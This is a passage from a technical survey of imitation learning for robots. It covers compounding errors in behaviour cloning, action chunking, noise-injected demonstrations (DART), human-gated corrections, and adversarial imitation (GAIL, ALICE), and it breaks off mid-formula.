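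Cloning isn't safe even for a robot that is stable both when left alone and with the expert in control, because a learner that reacts to a displacement in the wrong way can make the system unstable.

A one-dimensional example from Simchowitz and colleagues shows how a wrong reaction makes errors grow. Suppose a tool should stay at position 0, and its position changes according to

$$s_{t+1} = \pm 1.1\, s_t + a_t$$

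The learner is given the number 1.1 but not its sign. The expert knows both and could cancel any displacement in one step. But the expert's tool is already at 0, so the recordings only show that the right action at 0 is to do nothing. An earlier error now leaves the learner's tool 1 mm from 0. Any smooth policy is nearly a straight line close to 0, so its action at displacement $s$ is about $k s$ for some $k$. Each step then multiplies the displacement by $k + 1.1$ or $k - 1.1$, depending on the sign. Whatever $k$ is, at least one of these factors has a size of 1.1 or more. The safest choice is $k = 0$, and even then 1 mm becomes about 12 cm after 50 steps and nearly 14 metres after 100.

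This system is unstable to begin with, so it may not seem surprising that errors grow. The main result of Simchowitz and colleagues is that the same thing can happen when the system is stable. Their proof uses two systems that the expert's recordings can't tell apart. The state has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and the learner can push on each. With one choice of their parameter, the systems and their experts are:

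| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next $x$ | $1.4x + 0.6y + a_x$ | $-0.9x + 0.6y + a_x$ |
| Next $y$ | $-0.6x + 0.2y + a_y$ | $0.2y + a_y$ |
| Expert's $a_x$ | $-1.4x - 0.6y$ | $0.9x - 0.6y$ |
| Expert's $a_y$ | $0.6x$ | $0$ |

Both systems return to 0 if nobody acts. System 1 does so because a positive $x$ pushes $y$ down, and a negative $y$ then pulls $x$ back. Each expert also keeps its own system stable. The informative recordings all start with $x = 0$, and the expert keeps it at 0. In those states, both experts choose $a_x = -0.6y$ and $a_y = 0$, and the two systems respond identically.

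A learner that copies this behaviour cancels the effect of $y$ on $x$, which had kept System 1 stable. If it also reacts to $x$ by adding $kx$ to $a_x$, each step multiplies $x$ by $1.4 + k$ in System 1 and by $-0.9 + k$ in System 2. No single $k$ makes $x$ shrink in both systems, because $k$ has to lie between $-2.4$ and $-0.4$ in System 1 but between $-0.1$ and $1.9$ in System 2. The best compromise, $k = -0.25$, makes $x$ grow by 15% per step in either system, which is more than a thousandfold in 50 steps. Using the other system's expert is worse, since $x$ then grows by a factor of 2.3 per step. A learner that does nothing would be safe in both systems but fail to imitate the expert.

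To introduce an error in $x$, Simchowitz and colleagues start half of the runs in a separate region, where the correct action follows a complicated curve that no finite set of recordings determines exactly. The expert goes straight from there to 0, while the learner lands slightly to one side.

The resulting theorem covers smooth policies that depend only on the current state and are either deterministic or add the same random noise in every state. For every method that produces such policies, there is a problem on which the extra cost is at least on the order of $1.05^T$ times the error that a good learner can achieve on the expert's states, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. For half a minute at ten decisions a second, $1.05^T$ is over two million. Unless the learner can act in the environment, neither knowing the cost function nor using a cleverer training method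 helps. Knowing the system would help, because the learner could then restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable.

This is a worst case, and the two systems were constructed only to prove the point. Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated such a system. As training went on, the cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell, but the policy performed worse when run, so validation loss can be a misleading way to judge a policy. Random actions did worse than the learned policies at first but better in the end, because their effects died out instead of building up.

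### Ways out of exponential growth

The theorem also suggests what to change. In the one-dimensional example, a policy that isn't restricted to smooth reactions to the current position can do much better:

- It can alternate between $a = 1.1s$ and $a = -1.1s$. One of them has the right sign and takes the tool to 0, where it stays. The other makes the displacement at most 2.2 times as large before that happens.
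- It can remember what its first action did, work out the sign from that, and use the right reaction from then on.
- It can choose between the two reactions at random. After ten steps, there is a 99.9% chance that the tool has reached 0. Otherwise, the initial 1 mm has become about 2.7 metres, so this is a good bet only if the cost of a failure has a limit.
- It can use one reaction at some distances from 0 and the opposite reaction at others. This requires abrupt changes of behaviour close to 0.

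Two popular techniques in robotics have some of these properties. With *action chunking*, the policy chooses a sequence of actions at once and carries them out without checking the state in between. A *diffusion policy* starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into an action, so the randomness in its behaviour can differ from state to state. People usually justify diffusion policies by saying that human demonstrators do the same task in several ways. But in a simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, a diffusion policy did better than plain cloning even though the expert had only one way of doing the task, and adding chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. This evidence is preliminary because they ran the test on the system they had built to defeat ordinary cloning.

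If the system is unstable when left alone, changing the policy isn't enough. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for such systems, any method that learns only from the expert's ordinary recordings has exponentially growing errors on some problem, even if its policies are random, abrupt or able to remember the whole run. The proof requires a state with enough dimensions, about 43 for a run of 100 steps, so it doesn't apply to the one-dimensional example, which the tricks above solve.

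The remaining option is to change the recordings. Small random disturbances that keep moving the robot might spread the expert's states smoothly in all directions. With states spread this way, plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth even on unstable systems, provided the expert keeps them stable. In the example, a few recordings of the tool 1 mm from 0 would reveal the sign.

### Why acting without looking can help

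Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain why letting a machine act without checking the result can make a cloned policy safer, although control engineers are usually wary of it. If the learner's reactions make the system unstable, reacting less often gives the system time to settle.

Suppose a position follows $s_{t+1} = 0.9 s_t + a_t$, so displacements shrink without any action. The learner has the sign wrong and treats the factor as $-0.9$, so it chooses $a = 0.9s$. This would bring the position to 0 if the factor were $-0.9$, but it actually brings it to $1.8s$. A learner that checks the position at every step repeats this mistake each time, and the displacement grows 110-fold in eight steps. A learner that plans a chunk of eight actions at once plans $0.9s$ followed by seven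 zeros, since it predicts that the first action will suffice. The displacement jumps to $1.8s$, then shrinks by a tenth in each of the next seven steps and ends at $0.86s$. In this example, chunks of seven or more actions shrink the displacement and shorter ones increase it.

Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that if the system is stable when left alone and the chunks are long enough, the distance between the learner's runs and the expert's is at most a constant times the learner's error on the expert's states, with both measured as total squared differences. The constant doesn't depend on the horizon. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system, so fairly short chunks can be enough. The theorem also assumes that the learned policy would be stable in the system it implicitly predicts, as in the example, but ordinary training doesn't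 explicitly enforce this.

The benefit of chunking comes from carrying out several actions without a new observation, not from predicting them. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to hang up a tool. They trained policies to predict action sequences of various lengths, then varied how many of the predicted actions the robot carried out before observing again. Carrying out slightly longer chunks raised the success rate a lot, while the length of the predictions mattered much less. The policy could see the full state, so chunking wasn't just making up for missing information.

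Many robot arms meet the stability condition because the policy only chooses a target position for the hand, and a fast low-level controller moves the hand there and holds it. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task without such a controller, chunking performed very badly. Long chunks also keep a robot from reacting if someone moves the cup, because it doesn't look again until the chunk ends.

### Demonstrations with disturbances

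Pomerleau created examples of recovery by shifting camera images. A more direct way is to disturb the expert during the demonstration, so that it has to recover. Laskey and colleagues developed this idea into DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories). The expert stays in control, but the computer adds random noise to its commands. The recording contains the action the expert intended, not the noisy one the robot carried out.

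The noise should resemble the errors that the learner will make, which nobody knows until the learner has been trained. DART therefore estimates them in rounds:

1. The expert gives some demonstrations with an initial level of noise, which may be zero.
2. The computer fits a policy to them.
3. It compares the policy's actions with the expert's on recorded states and measures the pattern of the errors.
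4. It scales this pattern up or down to match a guess of the total error that the final policy will make.
5. The expert gives more demonstrations with the new noise, and the computer retrains the policy on all of them. Steps 3 to 5 can repeat.

For Gaussian noise, steps 3 and 4 have a simple formula. Let $e_t$ be the learner's action minus the expert's at step $t$, and let $\hat{J}$ be the guess of the final total error. Then

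$$\hat{\Sigma} = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} e_t e_t^{\top}, \qquad \Sigma_{\text{next}} = \frac{\hat{J}}{T\,\mathrm{tr}(\hat{\Sigma})}\,\hat{\Sigma}$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{next}}$ is the covariance of the new noise and $\mathrm{tr}(\hat{\Sigma})$ is the total variance of the errors over all joints. If the learner mostly gets the elbow wrong, most of the noise goes to the elbow.

Laskey and colleagues first tested DART on four simulated walking and running tasks, with a trained neural network as the expert. It matched DAgger on all four, while plain cloning fell short on two. On Humanoid, the most complex task, DART needed a third of DAgger's computing time because it retrained the policy less often. During training, DART's noise lowered the expert's reward by only 5%, whereas the policies that DAgger ran to collect data earned over 80% less than the expert.

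The researchers then asked four people to teach a real robot to reach a mustard bottle in a cupboard by pushing other objects out of the way. Each person gave ten ordinary demonstrations, followed by 30 more for each method. Policies trained with DART succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 49% for ordinary demonstrations. DART's noise had three times the variance of the errors measured on the first ten demonstrations, because the researchers expected larger errors once the robot was in control. Doubling that variance lowered the success rate to 72%, possibly because the noise made it harder for people to demonstrate well. With only four teachers and one task, the comparison between noise levels is weak evidence, but the gap between 79% and 49% is large.

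The theoretical argument for DART is less convincing because it doesn't show how much noise is useful. Laskey and colleagues bound the covariate shift using a measure of the difference between the learner's runs and the expert's. If the expert is deterministic and no noise is added, this measure is infinite as soon as the learner makes any error, so adding Gaussian noise always improves the bound.

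In a more informative analysis, Zhang and colleagues record some demonstrations with noise and others without, then train once on the mixture. If the system and the policies are smooth and the expert keeps the system stable, the learner's squared error in use is at most a constant times $T$ times its squared error on these recordings. This holds even if the system is unstable when left alone. The learner's errors and the noise both enter the system through the actions, so the noise moves the robot furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest. The expert therefore gives the most examples of recovery in those directions.

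In HalfCheetah, training on the noisy actions instead of the intended ones was catastrophic. Using only noisy demonstrations can also leave a permanent error, because in a nonlinear system their average path may differ from that of noise-free demonstrations. In the experiments, however, the exact share of noise-free demonstrations made little difference once there were enough noisy ones.

The two papers disagree about whether the noise needs tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that simple noise of equal strength in every direction performed as well as DAgger and DART on HalfCheetah, and they report that it was more reliable on Humanoid. Laskey and colleagues had found that such noise performed poorly and led to unsafe policies, most likely because they used more of it. Their untuned noise had a standard deviation of 1 for each component of the action, while the strongest setting that Zhang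 and colleagues describe for HalfCheetah shifts each component by about 0.4, on a scale from $-1$ to 1. If so, the noise has to be roughly the right size, but its shape may matter less than Laskey and colleagues assumed when they designed DART.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that, in theory, a learner doesn't need to question an expert repeatedly to imitate the expert well. This is a strong result against the usual case for DAgger, but it relies on smoothness, which physical contact can break. A hand approaching a cup either touches it or doesn't, so a small difference in position can have a large effect. They also warn that random disturbances may be undesirable in very dexterous work. Adding noise around good demonstrations teaches a robot to recover from small errors, but someone has to see the robot get into trouble to teach it what to do when a shirt is inside out or a box has stuck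 to the one beside it.

### Taking over from the robot

DAgger is the obvious way to do this, but people find it hard to give good labels while the learner is steering, as Spencer and colleagues noted. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) explain why in *HG-DAgger*. Drivers constantly adjust their steering to what the car does, and they lose that feedback when the learner is in control because turning the wheel has no effect. The problem remains when DAgger randomly chooses at each step between the person's action and the learner's. The car then seems to respond with a delay, and people tend to react by steering too hard. Pilots can cause an aircraft to oscillate in a similar way. Switching between two drivers can even make a car unstable when each would drive it safely alone.

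DAgger also risks accidents. It collects data on where a policy fails by letting that policy drive, and the early policies are the least able to recover. Giving the person a larger share of the decisions is safer, but it makes the data more like ordinary demonstrations.

In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the person decides who is in control. The learner drives until the person sees it getting into danger. The person then takes over completely, drives back to safety and returns control. Only the person's actions during these recoveries become new training data, and the rest of the method works as in DAgger.

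Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. All the learners started from the same cloned policy, trained on 10,000 labelled states, and the interactive methods then had five more rounds of about 2,000 labels each. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger. DAgger's performance became erratic in the later rounds, when the learner made more of the decisions. The researchers suspect that the apparent delay made the person's labels worse.

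They repeated the experiment with a real car and simulated obstacles. In 5,000 recorded steps, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. DAgger had one of each, and HG-DAgger had none. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are too small to show a difference between DAgger and HG-DAgger.

The moments when people take over can help identify risky states. The learner in this study was a group of neural networks, and Kelly and colleagues measured its uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. They recorded this uncertainty each time the person intervened and used the average from the later interventions as a threshold. In simulation, runs that began in states below the threshold had about a twelfth as many collisions per metre as runs that began above it. A finished policy could hand control to a more cautious program when its uncertainty exceeds the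 threshold.

Human gating only works where people can notice danger and react in time. DAgger's guarantee also doesn't carry over directly, because that guarantee requires labels for the states the learner visits, including those where the person saw no reason to intervene. The data won't correct small mistakes that never alarm anyone.

### Corrections for general-purpose robots

Human gating is now common in work on *vision-language-action models*, which are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *DeMaVLA* (2026) uses human gating to improve a model that folds clothes. When the robot is about to fail, a person takes full control and guides it back to a state it can continue from.

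Taking over a robot hand is harder than taking over a steering wheel, because the operator's hand may be in a very different position from the robot's. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes a system that makes the handover smoother. It stores the last five seconds of the robot's state so the operator can go back to a moment before the problem. A display shows the operator's pose next to the robot's to help align them. Control then passes gradually from the robot to the operator over two seconds. During this time, the system records the operator's own command as the training example, not the blend that the robot carries out. After each round of corrections, it starts again from the original model and retrains it on a mixture of new and old data.

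DAgger doesn't have to decide what to do with the moments before a correction, because its expert labels every state. If training treats a whole corrected run as a demonstration, the robot also learns the mistake that made the correction necessary. *RePO-VLA* (2026) argues that the run-up to a failure should never count as expert behaviour. One baseline in its experiments keeps only the expert's part of the run, as a separate demonstration. The method itself also uses estimates of how good each part of the data is. Its success rate at folding a towel rose from 30% to 60% when the amount of recovery data doubled, and to 70% when it doubled again. More recovery data clearly helped, but these figures are for the full method, not for corrections alone.

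A learner can also use a correction in different ways. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) compares its own method with two of them. One baseline follows HG-DAgger and trains the model to produce the corrected movement. The other leaves the original model unchanged and trains a second component to predict the difference between what the model would have done and what the person did.

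### What practice with a reward adds

A person's corrections can at best teach the robot to work as well as that person does by remote control, which is often slow. The robotics company Physical Intelligence has tried to go further by combining corrections with practice. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, call the method Recap. It starts from a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and then works as follows:

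1. The company trains the model on demonstrations of a particular task, such as making espresso.
2. The robot attempts the task many times. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator intervenes to correct mistakes.
3. A second network learns from all the data to predict how many steps remain until the task is done, with a large penalty for failure.
4. These predictions show which actions helped. If the network predicts 100 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 30, the robot is 20 steps ahead of expectations.
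5. The computer gives each action the label "positive" if its estimated advantage is above a threshold for the task, and "negative" if not. Corrections by the operator always get the label "positive".
6. The model trains on all the data, with these labels as an extra input. In use, the robot always gets the "positive" label as its input, so it produces the kind of action that went with success.

The labels let the robot learn from failed attempts, including the run-up to each correction, without copying them. They also remove the need for the usual reinforcement learning methods, which are hard to apply to this type of model. With the same data, two of those methods achieved far fewer successful folds per hour than training with the labels.

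Recap more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with a model trained on demonstrations and earlier data alone. The company ran the robot for 13 hours making espresso and for over two hours folding unfamiliar laundry in a new home.

Three of the experiments help to separate the effect of the reward from that of the corrections:

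| Task | Attempts per round | Attempts with corrections | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 | none | 50% more successes per hour; over 90% success |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar up | 600 | none | 97% success |
| Assembling boxes | 960 | 360 | twice as many successes per hour; about 90% success at folding and labelling |

Both T-shirt results came from the reward alone. In the collar experiment, the shirt always started in a position from which the earlier model often failed, so practice with a reward can remove a specific failure without anyone showing the robot the right behavior. On the first task, the success rate was already over 90% after one round, and the second round mainly made the robot faster. For the boxes, both kinds of data contributed, but Amin and colleagues list no baseline that uses corrections alone, so we can't tell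 how much each one helped.

They think corrections mainly fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't have found by itself, while practice improves the details and the speed. This is plausible because a robot that never gets a cardboard sheet unstuck receives no reward to learn from until someone shows it how. An operator also can't easily show a robot how to do everything 10% faster by occasionally interrupting it. Amin and colleagues point out that interventions disrupt the task and vary in quality even when experts make them.

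That last point is hard to reconcile with the rule that every correction counts as positive. *BEE* (2026) combines corrections with a reward more selectively. People's corrections tend to be consistent in some respects and variable in others. Someone who helps a robot insert a plug might always move it sideways by the same amount but approach from a different height each time. BEE trains a model to predict both the correction a person would make and how much it would vary in each dimension of the action. Reinforcement learning then has to stay close to the person's correction where the variation is small, but is freer to try something else where it is large.

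All of these methods take people's time. Recap needs someone to judge the attempts, intervene and put the objects back for the next attempt. *HIL-UMI* (2026) adds that methods that depend on physical robots are hard to run in many places at once, because each place needs its own robot and operator. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) tries to replace the person. When a robot model fails, AI coding agents write a program that can recover from that failure, and the program's successful runs become the corrective demonstrations for further training.

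## Can a learner correct its drift without an expert to ask?

HG-DAgger and Recap both rely on people to step in or judge the results. Often no such person is available, and the learner has only recorded demonstrations and a simulator or robot to practise on. Practice reveals which states the learner's own behaviour leads to, but there is no expert to show it what to do there. *Adversarial imitation* works without this guidance by comparing how often the learner and the expert visit each state and what they do there.

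### Comparing occupancy measures

A policy's *occupancy measure* is how often each pair of state and action occurs when that policy is in control. For a run of $T$ steps it is

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi) = d_\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

An occupancy measure is the state distribution multiplied by the policy. Behaviour cloning compares only the policies, and only on the expert's states. The cloned car that never returns from the grass does well on that comparison because it agrees with the driver on 99.9% of the driver's steps. But in a 1,000-step drive it spends 37% of its time outside the lane, while the driver never leaves it, so the two occupancy measures are far apart.

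The expected total cost depends on the policy only through this measure:

$$C(\pi) = T \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, c(s,a)$$

where $c(s,a)$ is the cost of one step. A learner that matches the driver's occupancy measure therefore drives as well as the driver by any standard of this form, including standards that nobody has written down.

Earlier methods took a detour. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program looks for a cost function under which the expert does better than other policies, then trains a policy on that cost function by reinforcement learning. Many versions repeat the second step over and over, which is expensive. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved that the two steps together amount to finding a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's, so a method can aim for that directly. (They use endless runs in which later steps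 count less, but the idea is the same.)

Matching a finite set of recordings exactly isn't a sensible goal. Almost every camera image on a new drive differs from all the recorded ones, so a car held to an exact match couldn't be anywhere that isn't in the recordings. Ho and Ermon therefore use a classifier, which can treat similar images alike.

### How GAIL works

The classifier in GAIL is called the *discriminator*. Its output, $D(s,a)$, lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that a pair came from the learner, not the expert. (Some later papers swap the labels.) For the car, GAIL works as follows:

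1. The car drives with its current policy, and the computer stores the states and actions.
2. The computer adjusts the discriminator slightly, so that $D$ rises on the car's pairs and falls on the driver's.
3. Each step of the car's drive gets the reward $-\ln D(s,a)$, which is high when the step looks like the driver's.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over the drive. A limit on how far the policy can move in one update keeps noisy estimates from ruining it.
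5. Steps 1 to 4 repeat, hundreds of times in Ho and Ermon's experiments.

Together, the two models are looking for a solution to

$$\min_\pi \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}\left[\ln D(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\ln\left(1 - D(s,a)\right)\right]$$

apart from an optional bonus for policies that keep some randomness. With the best possible discriminator, this minimises the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the two occupancy measures, a standard measure of how different two distributions are.

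The lane car shows how this can teach recovery without a single label for the grass. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, give the formula for the best discriminator:

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a) + \rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)}$$

The driver is never on the grass, so $D^* = 1$ there and each step on the grass earns $-\ln 1 = 0$. The car spends 63% of its steps in the lane and the driver spends all of them there, so a typical step in the lane has $D^* = 0.63/1.63 \approx 0.39$ and earns about 0.95. If the car has just left the lane with 600 steps to go, it earns nothing more by staying on the grass, but about 570 by getting back quickly and keeping to the lane. The recordings don't have to show how to get back, because they show where a good driver spends the time, and reinforcement learning can find the actions that take the car there.

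Without an expert to ask, the learner works out how to correct its drift by trial and error. When a car drifts out of its lane, the reward doesn't show which way to turn, so the policy needs enough randomness to return to the lane occasionally by chance. Training then makes the actions that led there more likely. Ho and Ermon point out that DAgger can get those actions directly from the expert.

A learner that goes over a cliff cannot discover a way back, but it can still learn from the reward to avoid falling. It loses the reward for every remaining step, so training strongly discourages the action that caused the fall.

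### Three bounds, three meanings of ε

Swamy and colleagues describe imitation as a game. The learner picks a policy, and an opponent picks a function that scores steps or actions so as to expose the largest difference between learner and expert. If the best the opponent can do is an average difference of $\varepsilon$ per step, the learner's extra cost has the following limits, leaving out constants:

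| What the opponent compares | Environment | Expert to ask | Example | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards on the learner's and the expert's rollouts | yes | no | GAIL | $\varepsilon T$ |
| Action values on the expert's states | no | no | behaviour cloning | $\varepsilon T^2$ |
| Action values on the learner's states | yes | yes | DAgger | $\varepsilon \mu T$ |

The first bound takes almost no proof. If no scoring function in the class can separate the two sets of rollouts by more than $\varepsilon$ per step, and the true cost is one of those functions, then their true costs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ per step, or $\varepsilon T$ in total. The other two bounds follow from the two forms of the performance difference lemma. In the last row, $\mu$ is the recovery cost, which Swamy and colleagues define over a whole class of possible costs because the learner doesn't know the true one.

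It's tempting to conclude that GAIL beats both of the others and doesn't even need an expert to ask. But $\varepsilon$ means something different in each row. Take the CLIFF example again, with a policy that goes over the edge at the first of 100 steps with probability 10% and otherwise copies the expert:

- Comparing rollouts, the policy spends about 10% of all its steps at the bottom of the cliff and the expert spends none there. So $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and the bound is $0.1 \times 100 = 10$.
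- On the expert's states, $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, as before, and the bound is $0.001 \times 100^2 = 10$.
- On the learner's own states, $\varepsilon$ is also 0.001, because no action at the bottom is better than another. With $\mu$ at about 100, the bound is again 10.

All three bounds give the same result because they describe the same policy. To reach $\varepsilon = 0.001$ when comparing rollouts, the policy would have to fall only once in 1,000 runs. Swamy and colleagues point out more generally that when mistakes are irreversible, keeping such an $\varepsilon$ fixed may require a per-state error rate that shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. The linear bound for GAIL is correct, but the difficulty then lies in making $\varepsilon$ small.

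Matching whole rollouts can take far more search than choosing actions one state at a time. Suppose there are two actions at each of 20 steps, and every sequence of actions leads to a different place. A learner that has to match whole rollouts may have to search through $2^{20}$ sequences, over a million, while one that chooses an action at each of 20 given states has only 40 options to consider.

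Xu and colleagues reach a similar pair of bounds for endless runs in which each step counts for a factor $\gamma$ less than the one before. The effective horizon is then $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 200 steps for $\gamma = 0.995$. If no step's reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size, then

$$\text{cloning: } \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{actions}}} \qquad\qquad \text{GAIL: } O\!\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{occupancy}}}$$

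The first $\varepsilon$ measures how far apart the learner's and expert's action probabilities are on the expert's states, and the second measures how far apart their occupancy measures are. Xu and colleagues say this doesn't make GAIL better overall. For a deterministic expert that the learner can represent, they also bound cloning's gap by a multiple of $\ln|\Pi| / \left((1-\gamma)^2 m\right)$, where $m$ is the number of recorded pairs. This bound is quadratic in the horizon for a fixed number of pairs, but a longer demonstration supplies more pairs. If the pairs in a demonstration were independent, one factor of the horizon would cancel, and the bound would grow linearly for a fixed number of demonstrations, as in Foster and colleagues' result.

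Their analysis is more useful for choosing a discriminator. A very flexible discriminator can use accidental details to distinguish the learner's behaviour from a small set of recordings, so fooling it doesn't guarantee good behaviour on new runs. One that is too simple can miss differences that matter.

The choice of what to compare also matters when the learner can ask an expert. In a toy problem, Swamy and colleagues trained a drone to fly through a forest using an expert that sometimes passed trees on the left and sometimes on the right. With DAgger, the drone averaged the two directions and flew straight into the first tree. More corrections didn't fix this. A variant of DAgger that compared the learner with the expert on avoiding trees, regardless of direction, got the drone through.

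### GAIL on the walking tasks, and cloning done carefully

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid figure run. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning on the true cost. Each demonstration contained only about 50 state-action pairs.

Spencer and colleagues later repeated the cloning part on many of the same tasks and got a very different impression. The table shows average scores as a percentage of the expert's in each paper:

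| Task | GAIL, 4 demonstrations | Cloning, 4 (Ho and Ermon) | Cloning, 25 (Ho and Ermon) | Cloning, 25 (Spencer and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 101% | below 0 | 83% | 103% |
| Hopper | 101% | 1% | 95% | 92% |
| Walker | 73% | under 1% | 24% | 97% |
| Ant | 75% | 38% | 77% | 80% |

GAIL performs best by a wide margin in the first two columns. It also did so on Humanoid, where it matched the expert with 80 demonstrations, while cloning reached only 59% of the expert's score with 240. Two older methods, which could only compare weighted sums of hand-chosen features, did worse than random actions on Ant. This fits the warning about overly simple discriminators.

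On Reacher, however, a task in which a two-jointed arm has to reach a target, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. With four demonstrations, GAIL scored lower on average than random actions, though its scores varied enormously from run to run.

Spencer and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks are too easy to show compounding errors. They attribute the weak cloning results in earlier papers to poor optimisation and the choice of model. Ho and Ermon used networks with two hidden layers of 100 units and ended cloning as soon as the error on held-out pairs stopped falling. Spencer and colleagues used 512 units per layer and 20 million optimisation steps. They think a fair test would score a new method on a scale from carefully optimised cloning to carefully optimised DAgger, instead of from random actions to the expert.

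The criticism is fair, but only for experiments with plenty of data. The improvement is large on Walker and smaller on HalfCheetah, while the Hopper and Ant results are much the same in both papers. Spencer and colleagues also don't mention limiting each demonstration to 50 pairs. If they used whole runs, which can last 1,000 steps on these tasks, their learner had up to 20 times as much data. They didn't test Humanoid or repeat the comparison with four demonstrations, so GAIL's advantage with very little data still stands. Later researchers did accept that the benchmarks were easy. In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Ren, Swamy and colleagues gave their learners 64 demonstrations, noted that plain cloning can match the expert under those conditions, and made the tasks harder by sometimes replacing the chosen action with a random one.

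### Reweighting the recordings

With a simulator, a learner can also work out which parts of the recordings matter most. ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), a family of methods from Spencer and colleagues, does this for the "Goldilocks" regime, in which the learner can't copy the expert perfectly but the expert occasionally visits every state that the learner reaches.

Its simplest version fits the expert's recorded actions as cloning does, but multiplies the loss on each recorded state $s$ by

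$$w(s) = \frac{d_{\text{learner}}(s)}{d_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

In the earlier example, the driver spent 0.1% of the time outside the lane and the cloned car spent 37%, so each recorded step outside the lane gets a weight of 370, and each step inside it gets about 0.63. The next policy will be accurate where the cloned car drives, even if that makes it somewhat less accurate in the lane.

The weights depend on the policy and the policy on the weights, so ALICE goes round in a loop much like DAgger's. It runs the current policy in the simulator, estimates the weights, adds the weighted losses to those from earlier rounds and retrains. With $\varepsilon$ as the weighted error rate and $\gamma_w$ as the error in the estimated weights, the guarantee is

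$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi_E) + \mu T(\varepsilon + \gamma_w)$$

With this method, error grows linearly, as in DAgger, but the learner never has to query the expert. The weak point is $\gamma_w$. In a 1,000-step recording, the driver would be outside the lane for about one step, and a weight of 370 would make that step count for over a third of the training. Spencer and colleagues suggest raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 to make them less extreme. A power of one half would reduce 370 to about 19, but it would also undo part of the correction.

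A second version, which uses the loss from an earlier method called FAIL, compares the *next* states instead. An opponent chooses a function whose values differ between the states the learner's actions lead to and the expert's states at the same moment. This avoids the weights, but the learner must always be able to return to the expert's distribution in one step. If recovery takes several steps, the errors can grow quadratically again. The third version combines the two losses.

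The paper has no experimental results for ALICE. The researchers wanted to test it, but cloning did so well on the standard benchmarks that it left no room for improvement.

They also hold that if the expert never visits some of the learner's states, only an expert who answers questions can prevent compounding errors. This is true of reweighting, which can't add states that aren't in the recordings, but it seems too strong as a general claim. The lane car in the GAIL example had no recordings of the grass, yet it could still learn to get off the grass if it had enough practice to find the way back.

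### What the practice costs

GAIL needed 25 million environment steps on most of the walking tasks and 75 million on Humanoid, about as many as reinforcement learning had needed to train the experts on the true reward. GAIL therefore removes the need to write a reward, but not the need for long training in the environment. Ho and Ermon expected GAIL to learn much faster if it started from a cloned policy. Kostrikov and colleagues later used a replay buffer to cut the number of steps by a factor of ten.

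Training is also unstable. According to a survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a small change in the discriminator's output can cause a very large change in the policy. The survey also reports that when demonstrations vary, GAIL tends to blend different strategies into one that no expert would use. An exact match of occupancy measures would reproduce every strategy in its right proportion, so the blending must come from the models or the training, not from the goal.

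Ren and colleagues trace much of the trouble to how the reward is chosen. In each round, the discriminator picks a reward under which the expert scores higher than the learner's policies so far. Other policies may still score higher than the expert, so a learner maximising that reward may go to a distant part of the environment that the expert would never visit. The discriminator then lowers the reward there, some other strange behaviour earns the most reward, and the search begins again.

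Some researchers have tried to improve the reward itself. Swamy and colleagues replaced the trained discriminator with a formula. In its simplest form, the reward is 1 at every recorded expert step, slightly negative along the learner's earlier rollouts, and 0 everywhere else. Their method beat GAIL on every task they tried. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a language model to search for better ways to turn the discriminator's output into a reward. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) supplements the discriminator's reward with guidance on the learner's individual actions.

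### Starting where the expert has been

If the goal is only to do as well as the expert, the learner doesn't need the best possible policy for each reward. Ren and colleagues prove that it is enough to keep up with the expert on average. Let $f_i$ be the step cost that the discriminator picks in round $i$ of $N$, and let $C_{f_i}$ be the expected total under it. Suppose the learner's policies satisfy

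$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ C_{f_i}(\pi_i) - C_{f_i}(\pi_E) \right] \le \text{Reg}_\pi$$

and the discriminator's regret, measured per step, is $\text{Reg}_f$. Then a learner that picks one of its $N$ policies at random for each run satisfies

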